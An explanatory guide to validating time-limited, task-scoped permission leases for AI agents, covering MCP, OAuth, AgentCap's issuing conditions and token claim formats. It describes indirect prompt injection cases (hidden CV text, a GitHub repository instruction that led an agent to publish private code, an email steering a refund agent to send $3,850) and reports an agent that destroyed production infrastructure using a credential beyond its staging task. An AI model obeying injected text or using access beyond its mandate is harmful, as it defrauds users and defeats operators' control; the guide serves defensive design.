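# How to validate capability leases for AI agents

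## What a capability lease is and when it is checked

A capability lease is a permission for an AI agent to perform named actions on named resources. An issuer grants it for one task, and it expires automatically. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program carries out each action the model picks and returns the result, and the model then picks the next action. Companies now give agents access to payment systems, code and private records, and the lease is one proposal for limiting that access to what the current task needs. Most designs date from 2026, and many are drafts or research prototypes.

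The example throughout is a shop's support agent. At 10:00 it receives a lease to make up to five refund calls until 11:00, on orders 4410 to 4420, with at most $100 refunded per order. The agent reads an email with instructions to send $3,850 to a stranger's account. Whether the money is sent depends on the agent's permissions at that moment and on what software outside the model checks before a call goes through.

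### Tool calls and standing authority

A language model acts on the world by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software then runs the function. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Under the MCP specification, the agent's program first requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, description and argument schema. When the model chooses a tool, the program sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and argument values. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and invoke them on its own, but it recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

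In most deployments, a credential then determines whether the caller may do this. An API key is a secret string that a service accepts from anyone who sends it, usually until somebody replaces it. OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, allows tighter control. The user approves an application, which then receives an access token that covers certain scopes. Scopes are labels for classes of access, such as reading mail or writing to repositories.

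A scope can still be very broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that accesses GitHub with a token carrying the `repo` scope. The token opens about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the user can reach. To summarise the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools there. A narrower token would be enough until the user's next task, fixing a failing build, which needs write access. So people tend to grant the broad token once and leave it in place. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) describes the same habit in companies, which typically give an agent credentials for every tool its role might need. The agent could instead ask the user before each extension, but Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its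 coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were surely fine, but such a high rate suggests that people had stopped reading them.

Excess authority can do damage even without an attacker. According to DZone's account of the PocketOS incident, an agent with legitimate authority to change the configuration of staging (a test copy of the system) destroyed production infrastructure instead. The agent had come across a credential that was not restricted to staging.

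### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An attacker with no credential can make this worse through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an agent will read in order to steer it toward the attacker's goal. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening model to approve it for interview. In the GitHub case, the instruction was in a public repository, and Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that it led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

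In SQL injection, a database runs an attacker's data as commands. This can be fixed because databases can keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate them; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and recommends deterministic safeguards (ordinary code, with no model in it) that limit what the system can do.

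The confused deputy comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had a licence to write files in its system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which was valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

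Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, but no way to specify which one to use for each file. Tymshare tried a new system call for switching between the two sources, but soon found applications that needed more than two. At one point the rule for opening a file required fourteen boolean operators.

A support agent with a standing key to the payment system is in the same position as the compiler. The email's author can't access that system, but the agent can. The system checks only the agent's key, so it pays out the $3,850.

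The agent in this story has more authority than refunds require, and it also uses that authority for whoever wrote the text it is reading. These two problems are easy to confuse. The first draft of *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a proposal for agent tokens, described a token for checking flight availability that can also buy the ticket, and called the resulting exposure the confused deputy problem. The June 2026 draft treats the confused deputy as a distinct problem, which seems right because the two problems need different fixes. Narrowing the permission removes the excess authority, but an email could still persuade the agent to issue an undeserved $90 refund on order 4415, because the lease in the example allows that refund.

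### Access control lists and capabilities

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable object that identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it in a stated way. An access control list, by contrast, belongs to the resource and records who may do what to it. Under Hardy's scheme, the Tymshare user would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have passed one, and the compiler would not have used its own licence to write the output.

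The MCP specification illustrates the difference with a server that keeps a shopping basket. The server can return an identifier for the basket, which the model passes back in later calls. For servers that authenticate their callers, the specification describes this identifier as "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorisation against it every time.

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, explain access control lists and capabilities with a single table of permissions, with resources down the side and people across the top. The row for a storage bucket is its access control list, which lets Kumar and Chiranjib read, lets Paramita read and write, and gives Tanya no access. Tanya's column shows her capabilities: nothing for the bucket, read access to a chat channel, and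 read and write access to a folder. Subramanian and Sengupta favor capabilities because agents may exist only briefly, and a system based on access control lists must edit the list at every resource whenever an agent appears. An agent that brings its permission along needs no such edits, and can hand part of that permission to another agent.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in a formal model that lists and capabilities are fundamentally different kinds of system, although the table might suggest that they are the same facts in two arrangements. One practical consequence is that a file name plus a list let the compiler's rights authorize the user's request, whereas a capability from the user brings only the user's rights.

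("Capability" has other meanings nearby. In most writing on AI it means what a model is able to do, and in MCP it can mean an optional feature that a server supports. Here it always means a permission.)

### What "lease" adds, and the other names for it

A capability lease expires at a time fixed when the issuer grants it, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense need not expire. The word "lease" comes from distributed systems, where it dates from 1989. Designs for agents usually also tie the lease to one task, and often add a budget that limits how many calls the holder may make or how much money it may spend.

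The term "capability lease" is recent and has no standard definition. An April 2026 blog post, *Give Agents Capability Leases, Not Root Access*, used it for a short-lived, task-scoped grant of access, with conditions such as how fresh retrieved information must be. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, define it more specifically as binding an operation, an object, arguments, a budget, an expiry and a limit on delegation. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a capability lease can be used only once. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes an "authority lease" that expires after a number of protected actions rather than elapsed time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, also use the term "authority lease", and distinguish what an agent may do in the current task from who it is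 and what it has shown it can do.

Other designers use different names for much the same thing. Subramanian and Sengupta call it a capability token. Tenuo, the company Niyikiza works for, calls it a "warrant", which ai-era.pages.dev's *Capability-Based Authorization for AI Agents* describes as signed, scoped and short-lived. "Grant" is also common, and designs for agent payments use "mandate". Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* simply describes a credential that is created for a task and expires with it. Someone assessing a product should find out what ends the permission and which component checks it, whatever it is called.

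### The parts and the token

The agent that receives a lease is its holder. A policy engine applies written rules to decide whether to allow the agent's request, and the issuer signs the lease. The enforcement point sits between the agent and the tool, where it verifies the lease and either lets the call through or stops it. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a prototype in which the policy engine is also the issuer and a separate gateway is the enforcement point. The gateway verifies each token immediately before it forwards the call to the tool server. The language model is on the holder's side, so it proposes calls but has no part in approving them.

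A lease is usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), a compact string with three parts: a header that specifies the signature algorithm, a set of claims in JSON (a common text format for structured data), and a signature. A claim is a statement, such as when the lease expires, that the enforcement point must check before relying on it. The issuer signs the token with a private key. The enforcement point holds the matching public key, its trust anchor, and can detect any change to the claims without contacting the issuer. Signing does not encrypt the claims, so anyone who obtains an ordinary signed JWT can read them.

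Written mostly with the claim names in Niyikiza's draft, the refund lease looks like this:

| Claim | Meaning | In the refund lease |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Who signed it | The shop's issuer |
| `jti` | Unique identifier | One value, never reused |
| `iat` | Time of issue | 10:00 |
| `exp` | Time of expiry | 11:00 |
| `cnf` | The holder's public key | The support agent's key |
| `authorization_details` | Permitted tools and argument constraints | Refund tool only; order 4410 to 4420; amount at most $100 |
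| Budget | Calls allowed | 5 |

The draft's common claims do not include a call budget, so the last row follows AgentCap, whose thirteen-field token also records the session and the declared purpose of the call. The `authorization_details` claim comes from Rich Authorization Requests, an existing OAuth extension. A lease can therefore be an OAuth token with unusually specific contents, and a team that already runs OAuth can keep using it. Niyikiza's draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it. The current version expires on 17 December 2026.

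### Two moments of checking

Before signing a lease, the issuer checks whether the request is justified. For the refund lease, this means checking whether the agent has a support task covering these eleven orders and whether the task needs refunds of up to $100. At each use, the enforcement point checks whether the lease is genuine, current and sufficient for the call. The issuer must have signed it and the presenter must be its holder; the time must be before 11:00 and calls must remain; and the tool, order and amount must fall within the lease's limits.

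The $3,850 transfer fails at the second moment. The lease is genuine and has not expired, but it covers only the refund tool. If the agent labels the payment as a refund, it still fails because the amount exceeds the $100 limit.

Suppose the agent reads the email first and then asks for a lease to transfer $3,850. If the issuer signs it, every later check, including the one at the tool, will pass and the money will be sent. A lease with the right limits also gives no protection if the enforcement point verifies the signature but never compares those limits with the call. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol puts the tool's name in an HTTP header so that a gateway can authorise a call without parsing its body. The name is enough to stop a transfer under a refund lease, but a gateway that reads only the name cannot tell a $90 refund from a $3,850 one.

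The designer chooses how long after issuing a lease the gateway can still act on it. The sample banking policy in AgentCap gives a money transfer a token that lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, so the gateway acts on a decision made at most 30 seconds earlier. The refund lease lets one decision at 10:00 authorize five calls over an hour, during which the agent may read any number of emails.

Designs also differ in how the first decision is made. AgentCap applies fixed rules. Zheng and colleagues let a language model draft the lease, and a deterministic checker then confirms that the draft stays within what the user authorised. *ToolFence* (2026) can have a language model decide whether to approve a proposed grant. The model receives the tool, its effect and the required origin of each argument, but not the arguments' values, and its instructions warn that a grant is more powerful than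 permission for a single call. A monitor then checks each call against the grant and its remaining budget. A mistake by the model can therefore become a valid permission, because the monitor only enforces the limits the model approved.

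## Checking a request before issuing a lease

A lease request is a structured message, and a language model writes part of it. When the support agent requests permission to make refunds, its model chooses the tool, the orders, the amount and the stated reason. Any email in the model's context may have influenced these choices. Other parts of the request come from software that the model doesn't control, such as a signature made with the agent's private key or a record of a person's sign-in. Most of the issuer's work is to distinguish the parts the model wrote from the rest, and to find evidence outside the model for what it wrote.

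The issuer has to establish which agent is asking, who it acts for, what authority it may receive, which task the lease is for and where the requested values came from. A mistake on any one of these can cause harm. If the payee is wrong, for example, the money goes to the wrong account even if the issuer identified the agent correctly.

### Which agent is asking

Any program that can reach the issuer can put an agent's name in a request, so the name doesn't prove who sent it. Issuers usually check the sender through client authentication. The operator registers the agent's program with the issuer, and the program sends a credential with each request, often an identifier and a secret string. A correct secret shows only that the sender has it, and the sender could be someone who copied it.

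With workload identity, a program doesn't have to store a permanent password that could leak. The platform that runs the program, such as a cloud provider, can identify it and gives it a short-lived credential that the issuer can verify. The issuer therefore has to trust the platform. The credential may also be too coarse for a lease. If one process handles forty support conversations, all forty have the same workload identity, and the issuer needs a session or task identifier to tell them apart.

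An agent can also prove that it holds a private key. In Subramanian and Sengupta's proposed scheme, the verifier sends a random string, the agent's software signs it, and the verifier checks the signature with a public key it already knows. The string changes each time, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded answer. The issuer can then name that public key in the lease's `cnf` claim, which lets the enforcement point demand a similar proof at each use. Someone still has to connect the key to an operator. Subramanian and Sengupta would publish the key in a document at the agent's web address and check it against a public directory, so the issuer relies on whoever controls the domain and the directory.

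The private key has to stay out of the model's context, since an injected instruction could get the model to print it. Subramanian and Sengupta keep the key in a "credential wallet", a separate process that returns signed results but never the key. An attacker might still get the model to request a signature, so the wallet applies its own policy. They recommend giving every refusal the same wording, because an attacker could work out the policy from refusals that differ.

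Even a perfect identity check only establishes which software sent the request. A genuine support agent would still pass the check after reading an attacker's email, even if instructions in that email led it to make the request.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Some agents have no identity except their user's login. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop and book appointments. According to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), Amazon began blocking Muse on the night of 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove it. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that applications that buy things for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

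Amazon also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, which relays reporting by GeekWire. Meta said in an announcement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

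Meta's precaution protects the customer's password, but the site still receives an ordinary customer login. That login opens account pages and order histories, and the site can't give the agent narrower permissions because the agent has no separate identity there. Amazon had made a similar complaint about Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an agent that shops for its users. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon alleged that it could not tell Comet's activity from a person's. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example through a user-agent string, and to stay on the public parts of the site.

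A user-agent string is a label that a program sends with each web request. It would help Amazon recognise honest agents, but it doesn't prove identity, because any program can send any label. Amazon evidently found some way to recognise Muse anyway, since shoppers who use it see a series of warnings. But without a verified identity, Amazon could in practice only let the agent in as a customer or block it. With a verified identity and a lease, Amazon could have let Muse search for products but not see the order history.

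It is less clear whether Amazon would have wanted that. Herrera (2026) reported on 25 November in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that the companies were in talks but had no deal, and that search results and advertising were two major issues. An agent that buys for people could bypass Amazon's advertisements, which are a $68.6 billion business. Better identification would give Amazon more options but would not resolve that conflict.

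The matter is legally unsettled too. An appeals court vacated Amazon's preliminary injunction in the Perplexity case on 4 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Digital Trends notes that claims based on Amazon's terms of service remain possible.

### For whom the agent acts

The issuer also has to know whose authority the agent will be using. It can establish this from a sign-in session, because the person had to authenticate to create the session and the model had no part in that. A sentence in the prompt such as "I'm acting for the finance director" is not proof.

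Companies usually handle sign-in through an identity provider, a central service that authenticates employees for many applications. Agents have tended to bypass this service, as Aaron Parecki, director of identity standards at the identity provider Okta, explained to SC Media. When an employee connects an agent to an application, the provider's log shows a routine sign-in. The application itself then gives the agent an access token, a step the company's administrators never see.

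Cross App Access is an extension of OAuth that brings the missing step back to the identity provider. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, specify it in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, and Attesto Phoenix's *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, the documentation of a software library, shows the exchange in practice:

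1. The employee signs in, and the agent's program receives a signed statement of who the employee is.
2. The program sends this statement to the identity provider and asks for access to a second application.
3. If company policy allows the connection, the provider signs a short-lived grant.
4. The program presents the grant to the second application's authorisation server, together with its own client credentials, and asks for a scope such as `records:read`.
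5. The server checks both and issues an access token.

The token therefore depends on evidence about both the employee and the program. The second application must already trust the identity provider for sign-in, so the method suits a company's own applications much better than it suits a shopping agent on an unrelated site.

Products already implement this part of issuing a lease. SC Media counted 25 companies among the early adopters. The MCP community adopted the draft as its Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026). InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reports that the protocol's team has since promoted the extension to stable.

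Under the extension, an employee signs in once and sees no further consent prompts for approved servers. An agent can start with a read-only token and request more access when it needs it, so there is less reason to grant a broad token upfront. But the employee doesn't see the later request either, and a malicious email can lead an agent to make one. The grant shows that the employee signed in and that company policy permits the connection, but not that the employee asked for this particular action. The application still sets how long the token lasts, as SC Media points out, so a company can't enforce short leases through its identity provider alone.

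### What the agent can do and what it may do

An agent that has proven its identity may still lack the competence or the permission to do a task. Wang and colleagues' design for agents that operate engineering software therefore has a competence record separate from the lease. The agent's own account of its skills is not evidence of either competence or permission. Competence has to be shown by test results that apply to the current versions of the agent and its tools, and permission has to come from someone entitled to give it.

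In the design, a checker compares the request with the competence record field by field, including the type of task, the objects, the operation and the expected effect. It records confirmed mismatches as violations, and required facts it cannot read, such as a tool's version, as unknowns. The issuer may sign the lease only if there are no violations or unknowns. A violation leads to rejection, but an unknown puts the request on hold until somebody supplies the missing fact. This distinction seems worth copying because an operator can look up a missing version number in a minute, whereas an agent that has never passed a test on the current version needs new tests.

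In Wang and colleagues' running example, one agent changes the geometry of a battery's cooling plate and another simulates the result. The first agent's lease to write the design file does not allow the second to run the solver, even if the first reports that everything is ready. The simulation agent must check the design itself and obtain its own lease. Wang and colleagues' prototypes implement only part of this, covering rules for tokens and versions and a fixed set of competence mismatches. They do not connect to a company's identity system.

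A perfect score on refund tests doesn't entitle the shop's support agent to make a refund today. A manager's authorisation isn't enough either if nobody has tested the agent on partial refunds. The issuer should refuse the lease in both cases.

### Which task: AgentCap's seven conditions

AgentCap gives the most concrete account of how an issuer can combine these checks. Its policy engine receives the agent, the session, the requested permission, a declared intent and the arguments of the tool call. It signs a token only if seven conditions hold. Suresh and Gao illustrate the policy with a rule for sending money:

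| Condition for issue | What the engine relies on | In the money-transfer rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is not in a sandbox | Its own record of the agent | A trust score below 0.3 puts the agent there |
| The catalogue contains the permission | The policy | `send_money`, a write to bank transfers |
| Protected arguments have acceptable provenance | A record of where values appeared | The recipient |
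| The policy permits the declared intent | The model's statement | `pay_bill` or `send_payment` |
| The agent's trust score is high enough | The agent's past calls and denials | At least 0.8 |
| The agent holds every prerequisite in this session | Tokens already issued | `get_balance` |
| The new token creates no forbidden combination | Tokens held in this session | The `financial_write` group |

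The engine runs the checks one after another, and any failure means a denial.

The trust score is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.8 by default. After a normal call, the engine raises the score by 1% of the gap between it and 1. After a denial, or a call that the surrounding system labels anomalous, it multiplies the score by 0.7. One denial takes a new agent from 0.8 to 0.56, and the money-transfer rule then blocks it from sending money until it has made 79 normal calls in a row. An attacker who can provoke a single denial can stop an agent from paying bills for some time. That is probably better than letting it pay the attacker, but an operator should choose the threshold and the starting score together.

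The prerequisite is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent under an attacker's influence can also meet it. It ensures that the agent obtained permission to read the balance before it asked to send money, which is the normal order of work.

The declared intent is the only condition in the table that the engine checks solely against the model's own statement. The model picks from a short list of purposes, and the engine looks for the choice in the list for that permission. If the email persuades the model to send $3,850 to a stranger, the model can declare `pay_bill`, and the check passes. The check does tie the token to a stated purpose, so the agent can't obtain a token for one purpose and use it for another. It also rejects mismatched requests, such as one to send money for the purpose of drafting a reply. The audit log keeps the declaration, so an investigator can compare it with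 what the agent did.

Evidence of the task has to come from a source the model can't write to. In a support system, this could be the ticket, if the agent can't create or edit tickets. For a personal assistant, it could be the user's instruction, which the application saves before the agent reads anything else. The issuer can then compare the request with that record, but someone has to decide in advance which permissions each kind of task needs.

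### Where the values came from

A bill payment can be a legitimate task and still go to the wrong person, so AgentCap also checks where selected arguments came from. The policy's author marks the user's instruction and certain fields that the application controls as trusted, and free text from emails, documents and tool results as untrusted. The author also lists the arguments that need protection, such as the recipient of a payment. While the agent works, AgentCap records which values appeared in which source. When the model proposes a payment, AgentCap looks up the recipient in that record and refuses to issue the token if the value appeared only in untrusted text.

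Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $60 to an account ending 4471, and an email gives an account ending 9902. A payment to 4471 passes, and would pass even if the email also mentioned 4471, because the user supplied the number independently. A payment to 9902 fails whatever intent the model declares. The engine doesn't have to judge whether the email is malicious or whether it influenced the model.

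The rule can block payments that the user wants. If the user says "pay the invoice that came this morning", the engine refuses because the account number appears only in the invoice. The policy's author could designate a list of approved suppliers as trusted, or the agent could ask the user for the number. If the user pastes the whole email into the instruction, the engine could allow a payment to an attacker's account, because it trusts everything in the instruction.

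The protection also covers only what the author has labelled. Suresh and Gao traced some of the attacks that still succeeded in their tests to arguments the policy didn't protect, and others to values from unlabelled fields.

A longer lease makes this check harder to apply. AgentCap issues a token for each proposed call, so the engine can check the actual recipient. The issuer of the refund lease can check only the limits, which are eleven orders and a maximum amount. It can confirm that the list of orders came from the ticket, but the model will choose among them later, after reading more emails. The issuer should therefore take the limits from trusted records and accept that the model may use any value within them.

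### Combinations that the issuer should refuse

Two harmless permissions can be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records and email anyone can leak those records. AgentCap's policy names groups of permissions that an agent may not hold together in one session. Before deployment, a separate program checks every pair of permissions. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it classified 28 pairs and found six that the policy prohibited. It also found that no agent could obtain `delete_customer`, because the rule on prerequisites conflicted with the rule on combinations. This error is safe in itself, but someone might later have loosened one of the rules in production to fix it.

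The elastic least privilege proposal by Parkinson and colleagues lets an agent have any two of three properties in a session, but never all three: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that can send information out or change something. The issuer labels each permission it grants with its properties and keeps counting them after the permission has ended.

The reason is clearest in the GitHub attack, which Parkinson and colleagues simulated with invented parameters. The agent reads the injected instruction while summarising a public repository's issues. From minute 92 it requests read access to one private repository after another and obtains eight. At minute 96 it asks to open a pull request on the public repository, which would make the pull request's contents public. The issuer refuses because the session already has untrusted input and sensitive data. Just after minute 110, the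 agent has used up its allowance for extra authority, and the issuer withdraws read access to all eight private repositories.

At minute 125 the agent asks for the pull request again. The issuer refuses because the session has already read sensitive data. The private code is still in the model's context, and the agent could paste it into the pull request. An issuer that checked only current permissions would count two properties and grant the request, because the agent no longer has permission to read private code.

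Short leases make this more important. If a token lasts 30 seconds, as in AgentCap's money-transfer rule, an issuer that counted only live tokens would have no record of what the agent had read half a minute earlier. The agent must also be unable to clear its history. Under the proposal, the issuer opens a session only when the owner starts a task, and any sub-agents inherit the properties of the agent that created them.

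The rule also blocks legitimate work, such as when a developer wants an agent to move private code into a public repository. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent must read the same material again. Parkinson and colleagues suggest either an exception that the owner approves for one use, or a trusted step that cleans the material and hands it to a separate session. They also acknowledge that the rule depends on correct labels. If somebody labels a tool as having no outside channel when it has one, the issuer will permit the combination that the rule forbids.

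### What a person has to approve

Some requests will need a person's decision because the stakes are high or the rules don't cover the case. An approval is useful evidence only if the person saw what the agent was going to do and the agent could not have produced the approval itself.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a practitioner's opinion piece, describes a hypothetical case in which an employee called Emily asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The assistant finds the dashboard in a catalogue, asks her to choose if two match, and shows her exactly what it will submit. Her confirmation creates a record of the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. The record expires if unused. The request system checks the submission against the record and accepts a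 matching submission only once. If the reply gets lost and the assistant resends the identical request, it gets the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation.

It is risky to have the assistant itself show Emily the request, because an assistant that an attacker has influenced could describe one thing and submit another. The comparison catches this only if the record contains what Emily saw. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the issuer write the explanation from facts it holds, such as the task, the permissions requested and the properties of the session. In their simulated attack, the owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during a job that was meant to summarise issues, which is hard to mistake for routine. The owner might well have approved 22 separate prompts that gave the agent's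 own reasons. Nobody has yet tested this on users, and they list it as an open question.

The agent must not be able to press the approve button. An agent that controls the user's browser may well be able to, because the page can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. Biometric Update accepts a signed-in session for routine requests. For riskier ones, it recommends something the agent can't supply, such as a tap on a passkey (a private key on the user's device that needs the user's touch or fingerprint) or a biometric check that a live person is present.

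After the approval, the service that grants access should read the details from the approved record rather than from the agent. In Emily's case, those details are the account, the dashboard and the access level. The service also rechecks that Emily is eligible and that the approver has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has since moved to another client, the request waits for review.

An approval inside one company's product is of little use to another company. Meta says that Muse prompts users to confirm sensitive actions, but a shop that receives an order from Muse has to trust Meta that the user did so. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, signed documents that the other parties to a payment can verify. In the original design, a user who is present signs a cart mandate for the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent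 to buy something later signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price. The card network and the bank receive a third document, the payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

The cart mandate resembles Emily's confirmation, since it leaves the agent nothing to decide about the purchase. An intent mandate is closer to the refund lease. The user approves limits, and the agent chooses what to buy and when within those limits, possibly after reading a seller's misleading description. In both cases the signature proves that someone signed the document with the user's key, but not that the user read it, so the wording on the screen matters as much as the cryptography.

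### The refund request from start to finish

At 10:00 the support agent asks for the refund lease on orders 4410 to 4420 and declares that the purpose is to compensate customers for damaged goods. In the notation of AgentCap's policy language, the shop's rule might look like this:

```
grant issue_refund {
  action: write
  resource: "payments/refunds"
  intent: [refund_damaged_item]
  trust: >= 0.8
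  requires: [read_order]
  ttl: 3600s
  budget: 5
  bound_params: [order_id]
}
```

The language has no field for a maximum amount, so the $100 limit needs an argument constraint in addition.

The issuer first sends the agent's software a random string and checks the signature on the reply against the registered public key. It then looks for the person who delegated the shop's authority to pay refunds, which is the support manager whose sign-in session started the task. The customers asking for refunds can't delegate that authority. Company policy lets this manager authorise refunds of up to $100, and the test records show that the agent has passed the refund tests with the current version of the payment tool.

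The declared purpose is on the list, but that is weak evidence. Better evidence is a ticket that the manager opened at 9:40 about a damaged shipment, which includes the eleven order numbers. The issuer takes the order numbers from the ticket, not from the emails, and checks in the shop's own database that the orders exist and that customers paid for them. The refund tool sends money only to the original card, so an attacker cannot change the recipient.

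This request fails the check on combinations. The agent reads customers' emails, which are untrusted, and order records, which are sensitive, and a refund changes something outside the session, so the three-property rule requires the issuer to refuse. The shop could divide the work, so that one agent reads the emails and a trusted program passes only validated order numbers to a second session. Or the manager can approve an exception. To request approval, the issuer displays the agent's name, the eleven orders, the limit of five refunds at $100 each, the largest possible total of $500 and the expiry at 11:00, and the manager confirms with a passkey. The rule that Parkinson and colleagues propose allows an exception for one use only, so a strict shop would ask the manager five times. The example shop accepts one approval for all five calls, and the issuer signs the lease.

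At 10:20 the agent reads the attacker's email and asks for a second lease, to transfer $3,850 to a stranger's account. The signature is valid and the session is the same, but the ticket covers refunds and contains no reason for a transfer, and the account number appears only in the email. The issuer therefore refuses, logs the request and lowers the agent's trust score to about 0.56.

The undeserved $90 refund on order 4415 needs no new lease, so the issuer cannot refuse it later. The issuer could have prevented it only at 10:00, by requiring a damage report for each order before including that order in the lease.

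## Writing the permissions and limits into the lease

After the manager approves the refunds, the issuer has to write the decision in a form that the enforcement point can check without judgment. A gateway can compare an order number with a list and an amount with a maximum, but it can't compare a tool call with "compensate customers for damaged goods", so most of the issuer's work is finding lists and maximums that fit the task.

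### From scope strings to authorization details

An OAuth scope string is a list of labels separated by spaces, such as `refunds:read refunds:write`. The application decides in advance what each label covers. With `refunds:write`, the support agent could refund any order for any amount. The shop could invent a label like `refund:4410-4420:max100`, but the issuer and the payment system would then need custom rules for parsing it.

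The Rich Authorization Requests standard (RFC 9396, May 2023) uses structured data instead. Its `authorization_details` field holds a list of JSON objects, and each object's `type` determines how to read the rest of it. The standard supplies only this container, and whoever defines a type chooses the contents. In Niyikiza's draft the type is `attenuating_agent_token`, and its `tools` field lists every permitted tool with rules for that tool's arguments.

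In many agent systems, permissions specify only the tool's name. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which are frameworks for building agents, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may use the particular values in a call before the call runs. A schema that checks the format of an account number will still accept an attacker's account number if it is well formed.

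The shop's refund tool takes an order number, an amount, a currency and a reason code. In the format of Niyikiza's draft, the refund lease could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "urn:example:shop:issuer",
  "jti": "01a2310c-0100-7c3e-9b41-5f0d8e6a7b21",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796122800,
  "cnf": {
    "jwk": { "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "SUPPORT-AGENT-PUBLIC-KEY" }
  },
  "del_depth": 0,
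  "del_max_depth": 0,
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
      "tools": {
        "urn:example:shop:issue_refund:v2": {
          "order_id": {
            "constraint_type": "one_of",
            "values": [4410, 4411, 4412, 4413, 4414, 4415,
                       4416, 4417, 4418, 4419, 4420]
          },
          "amount": {
            "constraint_type": "range",
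            "min": 0, "min_inclusive": false, "max": 100
          },
          "currency": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "USD" },
          "reason": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "damaged_item" }
        }
      }
    }
  ],
  "urn:example:shop:call_budget": 5
}
```

The two times are 10:00 and 11:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, written as seconds since 1970. Both delegation fields are 0, so the agent can't pass the lease to another agent.

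The shop added the last line to the draft's claims, and it is the weakest line in the lease because the draft requires enforcement points to ignore top-level claims they don't recognise. A gateway that implements only the draft would skip the budget and keep allowing refunds until 11:00. Moving the budget into a separate `authorization_details` entry of another type wouldn't help, because the gateway must ignore those too. An unknown rule on an argument, however, makes the gateway deny the call. The shop should therefore issue this lease only for a gateway that it knows counts calls, and should confirm that the sixth refund fails.

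### The constraint types

The June 2026 version of the draft defines nine types of argument constraint:

| Type | The argument passes if | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `exact` | it equals the given value | The currency is USD |
| `range` | it is a number within the bounds | An amount above 0 and up to 100 |
| `one_of` | it is on the list | One of the eleven orders |
| `not_one_of` | it is not on the list | Any order except 4413 |
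| `subset` | it is a list with only permitted items | Email goes only to named staff |
| `contains` | it is a list with all the required items | Email always goes to the support manager |
| `all` | it satisfies every nested rule | Named staff only, always including the manager |
| `any` | it satisfies at least one nested rule | An amount below 20, or exactly 45 |
| `wildcard` | always | A free-text note |

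The eleven order numbers are consecutive, so a `range` would be shorter, but a list lets the issuer leave out an order that has no damage report. Lists of forbidden values are riskier than lists of permitted ones. A `not_one_of` rule that excludes the folder name `payroll` still accepts `Payroll`, which some file systems treat as the same folder. A `one_of` rule rejects any spelling that isn't on its list.

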